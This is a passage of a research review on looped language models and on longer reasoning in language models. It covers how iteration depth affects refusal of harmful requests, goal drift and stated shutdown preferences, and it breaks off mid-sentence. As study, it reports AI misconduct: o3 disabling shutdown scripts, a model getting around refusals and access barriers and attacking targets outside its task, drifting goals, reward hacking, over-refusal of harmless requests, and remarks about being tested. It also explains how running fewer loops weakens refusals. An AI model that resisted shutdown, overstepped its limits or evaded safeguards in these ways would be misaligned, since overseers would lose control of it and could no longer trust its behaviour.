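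On competition mathematics, the looped models beat the ordinary model by 2.8 points with a maximum of two loops and by 3.9 points with a maximum of eight. Each maximum had its own separately trained model, so the larger gain did not come from running a finished model for more loops than it was trained on.

These stopping rules depend on how well the model predicts text, so a request that needs more loops for a safe answer may not get them. Azizi and colleagues checked this in Ouro by comparing harmful and harmless requests. With the exit gate set to stop earliest, the 1.4B-Thinking model averaged 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference was at most 0.06 loops in any model or setting.

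### Harmful answers at one to eight loops

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro at every loop count from one to eight on HEx-PHI, a safety test with 330 requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited content. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. At both model sizes, the answers became less harmful as the number of loops rose, including beyond four loops. At four loops, the smaller Thinking model gave about three answers with the worst score, and the larger one gave about one.

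Ouro's accuracy fell between four and eight loops, while its answers became safer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra loops keep improving safety even when they no longer help with knowledge. The base models lost so little accuracy that breakdown seems an unlikely explanation for their safer answers. But HEx-PHI contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would score as safer too. The researchers also report no check for garbled answers, which a judge might score as harmless, and they limited the base models' answers to 128 tokens.

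They also tested whether Ouro's answers change from one loop to the next. The model judged whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its answers after two loops matched those after three loops on 551 pairs and those after four loops on 361. From the fourth loop onwards, each loop's answers matched the next loop's on nearly every pair.

They interpret the early disagreement as genuine reasoning, because the later loops don't just confirm an answer the model has already chosen. But if every answer was yes or no, the third and fourth loops together reversed 64% of them, more than random guessing would. This suggests a less impressive explanation, since a general shift towards "yes" or "no" could produce the same result without any new judgement about individual pairs.

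They offer two explanations for the stability after loop four: the model never learned to reason further, or its state approaches a fixed point. Measurements by Olszowiec and colleagues count against the second explanation for Ouro-1.4B, since most of its latent states were still changing substantially at loop six. As in the cycling maze network, the answer can stay the same while the state changes.

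### Measuring refusal when the text also gets worse

Azizi and colleagues looked at the opposite change, running fewer loops to save money. They used 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests, including 100 of each kind matched by topic, and defined the refusal gap as

$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

The gap is 0 both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Another measure is how often a model gives real help with a harmful request, as judged by a second model.

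At low loop counts, a model may write text that is on topic but useless, and the judge can mistake this for harmful help. A filter therefore removes an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. At the full four loops, this filter keeps at least 92% of Ouro's answers.

Fewer loops can also change the length of an answer, or leave a Thinking model without an answer when it reaches its token limit. To check that such effects did not explain the results, they measured refusal in four ways:

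1. The model answers normally, up to a fixed length.
2. The program ends the model's written reasoning after a fixed length and makes it answer.
3. The program shortens each answer to the length of the shortest answer that the model gave to the same request at any loop count.
4. The model writes nothing, and the program compares the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a refusal.

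Before filtering, the first three methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other at two or more loops, and within 0.156 at one loop. The fourth method confirmed the effect in the two smaller models it covered but found no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking favoured the complying sentence for 41% of harmful requests at four loops and 77% at one. For harmless requests, the figures were 76% and 78%, so at one loop the model barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

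### What Ouro loses at lower loop counts

The table gives the main results for the two Thinking models. The safety figures include only answers that passed the filter. The third column gives the share of answers to harmful requests that passed it.

| Model | Loops | Answers kept | School mathematics | Refusal gap | Help with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 38% | 30.8% | 0.13 | 62.2% |
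| 1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 99% | 69.2% | 0.64 | 20.5% |
| 1.4B-Thinking | 3 | 100% | 79.2% | 0.79 | 5.4% |
| 1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 77.5% | 0.83 | 3.8% |
| 2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 96% | 51.7% | 0.46 | 34.4% |
| 2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 100% | 78.3% | 0.80 | 5.4% |
| 2.6B-Thinking | 3 | 100% | 78.3% | 0.82 | 3.8% |
| 2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 80.0% | 0.83 | 3.5% |

With its loops halved to two, the smaller model kept 89% of its mathematics accuracy but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often. When a larger model judged the responses, the rates were lower but showed a similar increase, from 2.7% to 16.3%.

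The larger model hardly changed at two loops. Its stack has twice as many layers, so two of its loops apply 96 layers, as many as four loops of the smaller model. The two models helped with 5.4% and 3.8% of harmful requests at 96 layers, and with 34.4% and 20.5% at 48 layers. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in other ways, but it suggests that refusal depends more on the amount of computation than on the number of loops.

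Azizi and colleagues say that refusal is the first ability the models lose. The evidence is strongest in the smaller Thinking model, which at one loop kept 40% of its mathematics accuracy but only 16% of its refusal gap. In the other two models they compared this way, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

Two ordinary language models behaved differently when the researchers removed layers from them. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap and 63% of its mathematics accuracy. Larger cuts left these models unable to answer at all. Removing layers differs somewhat from stopping early, because Ouro learned to produce an answer after every loop, whereas an ordinary model is not trained with layers missing.

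Averages also hide changes in both directions. Azizi and colleagues calculated the effect of choosing the best loop count for each request with the outcomes already known. Before filtering, this would give Ouro-1.4B a refusal gap of 0.90 with an average of 1.5 loops, compared with 0.71 when it always uses four. So for some requests, the model responded correctly with fewer loops and wrongly with four. Knowing only which requests were harmful would give little of this improvement, because the best loop count varies from one request to another.

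### Recognizing harm and acting on it

Zhu and colleagues think Ouro becomes safer because it gets better at recognizing harmful requests. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", and projected the model's latent states onto the plane in which they vary most. The two groups moved further apart with more loops, and most of the unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary.

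Azizi and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests could already be distinguished from the model's latent state after one loop. They trained a linear probe to classify the requests and measured how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the score was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four (chance is 0.5).

The two findings are compatible because a plane chosen to capture the most variation can miss a difference that a probe finds elsewhere in the state. The later loops also change where the information is in the state. Azizi and colleagues calculated the direction in the latent state associated with refusing after each loop, and compared it with the direction at full depth. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.49 after one loop, 0.91 after two and 0.99 after three. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which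 keeps more of its refusals, the similarity was 0.84 after one loop.

A state with two numbers is enough to show how this could work. Let u be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and suppose that the readout ignores u and refuses only if the second number, v, exceeds 0.8. If v starts at 0 and each loop moves it halfway towards u, its values for a harmful request are:

| Loops | u | v | Output |
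|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | helps |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | helps |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | refuses |
| 4 | 1 | 0.94 | refuses |

A probe that reads u can recognize the request perfectly after one loop, while a plot of v alone shows harmful and harmless requests separating gradually. Every loop applies the same rule, but the computation is still incomplete after two loops. Further loops bring v closer to 1 without changing the output.

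In the real models, a probe may partly detect the wording or topic of the requests, because it learns from labelled examples and only some of the harmful and harmless requests had matching topics. As in Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku experiments, finding information in a state also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Azizi and colleagues therefore altered the latent state and observed the effect on the answers. In Ouro-1.4B, refusal at full depth depended heavily on the direction they had found, but in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking the dependence was slight, so other parts of the state must contribute too.

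Their account also goes only up to four loops. The refusal direction has almost reached its final position by the third loop, so its movement does not explain why Zhu and colleagues saw harmful answers become even rarer between five and eight loops.

### Safety training at random depths

If safety training requires a refusal only after the last loop, the model could still behave differently after earlier loops, just as the one-number network could be right at depth 2 and wrong at depth 1. Azizi and colleagues therefore compared two ways of training the same model to refuse, both using 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,200 ordinary examples. The standard method computes the loss after the last loop, while the random-depth method computes it after a loop chosen at random for each example.

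With either method, Ouro-1.4B helped with about 1% or less of harmful requests, even at one loop. But with the standard method, the one-loop model also refused 87% of harmless requests. With random depths it refused 59%, which is still too many for a useful assistant. Over three training runs, the refusal gap at one loop averaged 0.07 with the standard method and 0.43 with random depths.

The paper says that random-depth training does not reduce accuracy at full depth. In the main run, the random-depth model matched the original model's 78.3% on school mathematics. But averaged over the three runs, its accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 78.9% for the standard method, so random-depth training may reduce accuracy slightly.

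Huginn needed safety training before the comparison could mean much, because the released version helped with 46% of harmful requests even at 32 loops. These are the results after training:

| Loops | Standard: harmful help | Standard: refusal gap | Random depths: harmful help | Random depths: refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | −0.19 | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 43.2% | −0.05 | 2.7% | 0.12 |
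| 4 | 19.4% | 0.45 | 4.0% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 4.0% | 0.52 | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 16 | 3.1% | 0.57 | 2.3% | 0.53 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.57 | 1.9% | 0.53 |

The standard model's first two figures are unreliable because the filter kept only 12% and 43% of the answers, so the researchers base their comparison on the 19.4% at four loops, where it kept 84%. Training at random depths kept harmful help at or below 4.0% at every loop count. But at one loop, the model trained this way refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, and from four loops upwards it distinguished between them slightly less well than the standard model. Part of its safety therefore comes from being more cautious in general.

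### Refusal as an objective or a trained response

Ouro arguably pursues a different objective at two loops. The smaller Thinking model still writes fluently and solves most of the mathematics problems. It can also still refuse, and turns down 71% of harmful requests. But when helping conflicts with avoiding harm, it chooses to help about five times as often as it does at four loops. Judged only by the requests where the two conflict, it gives more weight to helping.

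But an objective should explain more than one kind of behaviour. A model that aimed to prevent harm might also warn users about dangers they had not noticed, or avoid harmful side effects when nobody had asked for anything harmful. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Azizi and colleagues tested whether such behaviour changes with the number of loops. They measured refusals, which a model can learn by imitating examples. The one-loop model that refused 87% of harmless requests also looks more like a system that refuses too broadly than one that weighs harms.

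The smaller model's behaviour at two loops is therefore best described as a trained response that the model has not finished computing. This explains why recognition comes before refusal and why the larger model, with more layers per loop, needs fewer loops. The disposition still depends on the iteration count, and it matters for safety even if no objective lies behind it. Training with random depths raised Ouro-1.4B's refusal gap at two loops from 0.57 to 0.70, which suggests that the delay is not inherent in the design.

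The large effect also comes from running fewer loops than in training. Adding loops has smaller and mostly favourable effects. Ouro's answers to plain harmful requests became safer as loops increased up to eight, and Huginn's rate of harmful help hardly changed between 8 and 32. But Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* that more loops do not always make a model safer under adversarial prompts. Ouro's improvement beyond four loops may come from getting better at distinguishing which requests to refuse, or from simply refusing more of them. The refusal gap would help to tell which, but Azizi and colleagues measured it only up to four loops, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

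## Observations of language models that reason longer in text

Most language models get extra computation by writing out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have measured how this affects behaviour in models far more capable than Ouro. Their results may not apply to iteration in general, because written reasoning adds to the text the model is working on, while another loop in Ouro leaves that text unchanged.

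A chain of reasoning does resemble iteration, because the model applies the same weights to produce every token. Let c_t be the text so far, beginning with the question. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program draws one and adds it to the text:

$$w_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, w_{t+1})$$

The text a language model has written so far plays the same role as the latent state in a looped network. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering has run its layers about 1,000 times, and each run can build on the tokens produced by earlier runs.

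A recurrent network can overwrite its state, whereas a chain of reasoning only adds to the text. A mistaken sentence stays in the text and can affect everything after it. The text also keeps growing until the answer, so it can't settle into a fixed point. Each token is sampled randomly, so two runs on the same question can produce different reasoning.

The most important difference is that each word the model writes becomes new input. If a model writes that it feels reluctant about something, it will tend to continue in keeping with that sentence, much as it would if a user had typed it. Longer reasoning therefore changes the context as well as the amount of computation. An effect of longer reasoning may come from the added words, in which case there is no reason to expect it in a network that loops without writing text. Likewise, Ouro refuses more reliably with more loops, but this doesn't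 show that longer written reasoning has the same effect.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of open-weight models. In the counting tasks, the model reads that it has, say, an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. In another task, it predicts students' grades from facts such as their hours of study and sleep. The third kind of task is a logic puzzle in which many clues together determine who has which property. The researchers also used 15 existing sets of safety questions.

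The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in three ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning, for example by giving it a token budget. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In the last version, they set a budget but told the model that it didn't have to use all of it.

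Only the versions of the experiments that set a reasoning budget resemble choosing how many iterations a recurrent network runs at test time. When a model sets its own reasoning length, it may write more because it is already having difficulty, so the extra length could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. Even the budgets controlled the models' actual reasoning length only loosely.

Gema and colleagues describe five kinds of failure. The first is distraction, which occurred mainly in Claude models. On the counting task with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. The accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% when it chose how long to reason and the question contained five distractors.

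OpenAI's models resisted distractors better, but familiar wording misled them. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes, such as one about shared birthdays that only asked how many rooms there were. o3 tended to apply the real paradox's complicated solution. It did better with more distractors, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

The third failure appeared in predicting grades. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. On the logic puzzles, all the models had trouble keeping track of the clues in long chains. In their longest answers, they often tried every possible arrangement and went back over deductions they had already made.

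The first four look like losses of competence. A model that counts three fruits is very probably still aiming for the right count. However, models also repeatedly tried to use all the information in the prompt, which hints at a fixed but wrong rule. Such a rule would be in the weights from the start, and would do little harm in a short answer and more in a long one. The only evidence for it is a reading of transcripts, though, and using everything in the prompt is often right.

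### Stated preferences about being switched off

The Survival Instinct set of safety questions asks models about being turned off. In a typical question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model says whether it is okay with this. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

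Sonnet 4's explanations also changed. Without reasoning, it usually denied having any sense of self-preservation, but with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to lose the ability to help people and expressed uncertainty about whether this preference was real or simulated.

Gema and colleagues focused on this set because it showed the clearest trends. Results on most other sets were flat or noisy for all models. With 15 sets and nine models, a few clear trends could appear by chance, so the result for Sonnet 4 is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

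Even if the trend is real, it does not establish a new objective, because choosing an answer in a questionnaire does not bring about any outcome. The answers are also not very consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) shows Sonnet 4 answering a question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. A figure of 47% is close to chance, whereas an agent with a firm aim of staying switched on should object nearly every time, unless it was hiding the aim.

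Models' actions can also differ from their stated preferences. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarizes tests in which a script is about to shut down a model that is working on a task. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs, although it had been among the more accepting models in the questionnaire. Claude models nearly always complied. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, o3 interfered in only 7 runs, which suggests that much of its resistance came from pursuing the task rather than its own survival.

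Another measure shows the opposite trend. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how much a model's judgements change with the role it plays, in ways that favour its own survival. More reasoning lowered this score, and removing the reasoning from one model raised it from 41.6% to 85.6%. Some of the drop may be misleading, because longer reasoning sometimes led models to notice that they were being tested for self-preservation.

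### Goal drift in long tasks

An agent acting in a simulated world provides better evidence than a questionnaire because its actions have consequences there. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage the investments of an imaginary firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, gives the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available stocks have either low emissions and low profits or high emissions and high profits, so the agent can't pursue both low emissions and high profits with the same purchase.

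In one version, the agent receives emails and news articles that pressure it towards the other goal, but it is never told to switch. For example, a pension trustee might complain about low returns. In another version, the agent must first pursue profit for 2 to 64 trading quarters as a means to its environmental goal, then return to that goal by itself.

To measure drift, the researchers compare each run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no change of goal. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks serving its assigned goal, the score for drift through action is

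$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \varphi_{\text{baseline}} - \varphi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks at baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, where the agent fails to sell stocks left over from the temporary goal. It compares the share of the portfolio in those stocks at the end of each run.

All four models drifted from their assigned goal to some degree. Under pressure and with a plain statement of the goal, their scores for drift through action reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the scores for both goals. The agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust. It never drifted through action in 240 runs with a temporary goal, but it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction in the hardest condition.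 GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

At the end of each run with a temporary goal, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was following. The models that drifted more also more often named the wrong goal or a mixture of the right and wrong goals. Stated goals can therefore be informative when someone has checked them against the model's actions.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift under 30 quarters of pressure with profit as the goal. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini play the first 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and gave its whole history to a newer model. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini mostly continued the drift. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned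 to the assigned goal.

In the hardest test, each newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary environmental goal and another ten when it should have been pursuing profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old environmental stocks.

That behaviour is hard to classify, because an agent that buys for profit but neglects to sell seems to have the right goal and pursue it badly. Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget and the same models had recovered perfectly in other tests. With a less explicit prompt, GPT-5-mini had drifted as well, so some apparent drift comes from uncertainty about the instructions. The result also depends on the setting. Most models that inherited a drifting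 history recovered when the task was instead to order the queue in a hospital emergency room.

### Context or computation

A long task gives an agent both more computation and a longer history. Arike and colleagues tried to find out which of these causes agents to drift from their original goal. They first replaced the period when the agent pursued a temporary goal with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions can't explain most of it. Next, they kept the portfolio an agent had built but deleted the history of how it got there. Drift no longer rose with the time spent on the temporary goal.

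They concluded that agents mainly copy the pattern of their own past actions. In a further test, they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, and drift scores rose with the number of replies replaced. This is weaker support than it seems, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, so its high score reflects a breakdown rather than pursuit of a competing goal.

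Menon and colleagues' handover is more direct evidence that context affects which goal a model pursues. The same model, with the same weights and instructions, kept its goal when it continued from its own history but often lost it when it continued from another model's. In the notation for recurrent networks, the researchers changed the input x, so their result doesn't show whether extra iterations change the objective.

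Their comparisons of standard models with versions that reason before acting come closer to varying computation alone. In one test, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version showed a strong ability to switch. Reasoning versions also resisted inherited drift better under pressure, though reasoning did not help Sonnet in the tests with a temporary goal. In these experiments, agents tended to move away from their goal as their history grew longer, and more reasoning at each step tended, if anything, to help them return to it.

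If a model already tends to misbehave, more reasoning may strengthen that tendency. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examines models with varying degrees of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the task. In partly misaligned models, longer reasoning was accompanied by more of the internal activity associated with hacking. It did not introduce this activity in aligned models, and the effect was weaker in thoroughly misaligned ones. These results are consistent with longer reasoning making a fixed but wrong objective more visible, although internal activity is only indirect evidence of what a model will do.

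### Consistent errors and scattered errors

If longer reasoning gave a model a new objective, its answers should shift in a consistent direction. If it only made the model less reliable, they should scatter. Hägele and colleagues use a standard formula to separate the two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

For numerical answers, the error is the average squared distance from the right answer. The bias is the distance of the average answer from the right one, and the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Suppose that the right answer is 10 and a model answers four times:

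| Reasoning | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Long, aiming at 16 | 15, 17, 15, 17 | 16 | 36 | 1 | 37 | 0.03 |
| Long, with more scatter | 7, 17, 7, 17 | 12 | 4 | 25 | 29 | 0.86 |
| Long, aiming at 20 in half the runs | 11, 13, 19, 21 | 16 | 36 | 17 | 53 | 0.32 |

Accuracy gets worse in all three long cases. A new aim shared by every run appears as bias and lowers the variance share, whereas greater scatter among runs raises it. The share can also rise when only some runs acquire a new aim, as in the last row, where half of the runs have one and the share rises from 0.20 to 0.32.

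Hägele and colleagues call the variance share error-incoherence. They measured it on exam questions, programming problems and safety questions for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 answers per question. For exam questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and for programming problems, they recorded which tests the model's code passed. Across these tasks, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

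Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more than the median amount of reasoning had a clearly higher variance share than the rest, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another explanation, that a long argument can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

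The results for set budgets avoid part of this problem because the researchers, not the model, chose how much reasoning to ask for. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. This comparison is the closest to adding iterations, and its effect was small and mostly opposite to the headline result. Since accuracy improved, the lower variance share more likely came from the models catching some of their random slips than from a new shared aim.

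Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimizes a bowl-shaped function step by step. Each model predicts a step from its current position, and its output determines the next position, so this is a kind of iteration through text. Variance's share of the error rose with the number of steps. In larger models, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where the minimum was before learning to reach it reliably.

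Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error that comes from variance doesn't measure the absolute size of either variance or bias. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent, although both errors are tiny. The share can also rise while bias grows, as long as variance grows faster. Detecting a new objective would require looking at the size and direction of the bias.

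The tasks also limit the conclusion. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They expect bias to dominate where such a mismatch exists. Their results therefore give some reason to doubt that longer reasoning produces new aims on ordinary tasks, but they provide little evidence about models that have already learned a wrong aim.

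### Reasoning effort in recent models

Developers now offer several levels of reasoning effort, and some of their safety reports give results by level. More effort does not always make a model more competent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort.

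OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped limits at maximum effort:

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a second model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a barrier such as an access-denied error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

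In all these tests, finishing the task conflicts with respecting a limit. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult and ran them without its usual safeguards. Both models had the same effort setting, so a high setting doesn't by itself produce the behaviour, and training can evidently reduce it. But the figures compare two models at one effort level, and testing whether effort changes what a model aims at requires running the same model at several levels.

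The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Longer reasoning has more room for such remarks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the test more often. Partly because Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested so often, Apollo did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. A model that behaves better at higher effort might only be better at spotting tests.

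Britain's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking contests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's software. In the runs most likely to go wrong, it always considered in its reasoning what the contest allowed, but often attacked anyway. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra also frequently suspected that the contest was a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

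The length of the written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable measure of how much reasoning a model has done. With written reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models. It also reportedly loops some of its layers. If so, some of its computation does not appear in the text, and comparing levels of reasoning effort would not by itself show what the loops contribute.

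## How to test whether extra iterations changed the objective

In a looped network, unlike in a model that reasons in text, a laboratory can set the number of iterations exactly and keep the weights and the input the same. No experiment described so far combines this control with conflict cases in which two named objectives are equally easy to achieve. A laboratory could do so as follows:

1. Write down the candidate objectives, and the output each one predicts for every test case, before running the network.
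2. Build conflict cases in which the candidates require different outputs but are equally easy to achieve.
3. Run the trained network on each case, and read out its answer at many depths.
4. Score every answer against every candidate, and count the answers that fit none of them.
5. Compare the depths on the same cases.
6. If the preference has moved, vary the cost of each objective and examine the latent state to find out why.

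### Candidates and matched conflict cases

The list of candidates should include the intended objective, other objectives that fit the training data, and simple rules such as "go to the nearer target" or dead-end filling. An objective that depends on the iteration count could fit any result, so it belongs on the list only as a last resort.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formally define a conflict case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze. Under their definition, a level can distinguish "go to the corner" from "go to the cheese" if at least one of the best ways to reach the corner does badly at getting the cheese. This is too weak for a test of objectives, because if the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a mouse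 heading for the corner may collect it by chance. In a good test case, every good solution for objective A fails at objective B, and vice versa.

Research on image recognition shows why the two objectives must be equally easy. A popular benchmark combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and calculates a network's preference for shape as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

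where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that one of the two is often much easier to see. In one picture, an elephant's texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognizable, so the answer "elephant" reveals little about preference.

In a looped network, an objective is also easier if it needs fewer iterations. A network whose objective weights two targets, A and B, equally may reach only the nearer one after 5 iterations. To check for this, researchers can test each target alone and plot success against the number of iterations. The two curves should coincide if the targets are equally easy to reach. Researchers can also pair every case with a copy in which A and B swap places, so that a habit such as turning left cancels out.

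Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used similar twins. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid to a goal square. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or exchanging start and goal, did not significantly change its performance. But when two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. This is a reason to include a target that gives no reward among the candidate objectives.

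### Reading and scoring the answers

A single run of 50 iterations can provide the network's answer at every depth up to 50, because reading out an answer does not change the latent state. If the starting state is random, using a single run also ensures that all depths share the same starting state.

Looped language models need more care, because the text they generate becomes part of their input, so the inputs soon differ between runs with different numbers of iterations. Comparing the probabilities of fixed sentences, as Azizi and colleagues did in one of their measurements, avoids this. Tests that generate text need a filter for broken answers, like the one they used.

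Researchers should let the network give any answer and record those that fit no candidate. The image benchmark allows only a few preselected classes. Kim and colleagues found that when all classes were allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the benchmark's pictures and the texture in 21%. Restricting the choice raised these figures to 20% and 30%, and raised the apparent shape bias from 16% to 40%.

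The ratio also doesn't measure competence. Kim and colleagues note that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. A report on iteration depth should therefore give both the network's preference and how often it reaches any candidate objective.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory tests a maze network on 200 conflict cases, each with a target A and a target B that are equally easy to reach. The table shows an invented result at 5 iterations and three possible results at 50. A's share is the number of trials in which the network reaches A divided by the number in which it reaches either target.

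| Result | A | B | Neither | Reaches a target | A's share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 iterations | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40% | 50% (39–61%) |
| 50: more competence | 95 | 95 | 10 | 95% | 50% (43–57%) |
| 50: shift in preference | 40 | 150 | 10 | 95% | 21% (16–27%) |
| 50: breakdown | 20 | 20 | 160 | 20% | 50% (35–65%) |

The intervals use Wilson's method, one of those that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides in a program library for comparing language models.

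In the first result at 50 iterations, the network reaches a target far more often but shows the same overall preference. In the second, it is equally competent, but A's share has fallen by 29 percentage points. In the third, it reaches a target in only 40 trials, so the interval for A's share is wide. The laboratory should look at the other 160 answers before calling this breakdown. If most of them led to the same corner of the maze, the list of candidate objectives would be missing one.

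### Comparing the same trials

If the laboratory treated the two depths as separate samples, the 95% interval for the fall of 29 points would be 17 to 41 points. This looks like strong evidence of a shift, but the trials that reach a target at 5 iterations are the easy ones, while at 50 they include many harder ones. The network might always have favoured B in hard mazes. Two invented sets of trials produce the same totals:

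| From 5 to 50 iterations | No trial switches | Many trials switch |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 40 | 14 |
| A to B | 0 | 26 |
| B to A | 0 | 3 |
| B to B | 40 | 37 |
| neither to A | 0 | 23 |
| neither to B | 110 | 87 |
| neither to neither | 10 | 10 |

In the first set, every trial that reaches a target at 5 iterations reaches the same target at 50, so the fall in A's share comes entirely from the harder trials. In the second set, A's share also falls among the 80 trials that reach a target at both depths, from 50% to 21%.

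McNemar's test uses only the trials that switch. If depth made no difference to preference, a switching trial would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b switches from A to B and c from B to A, the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

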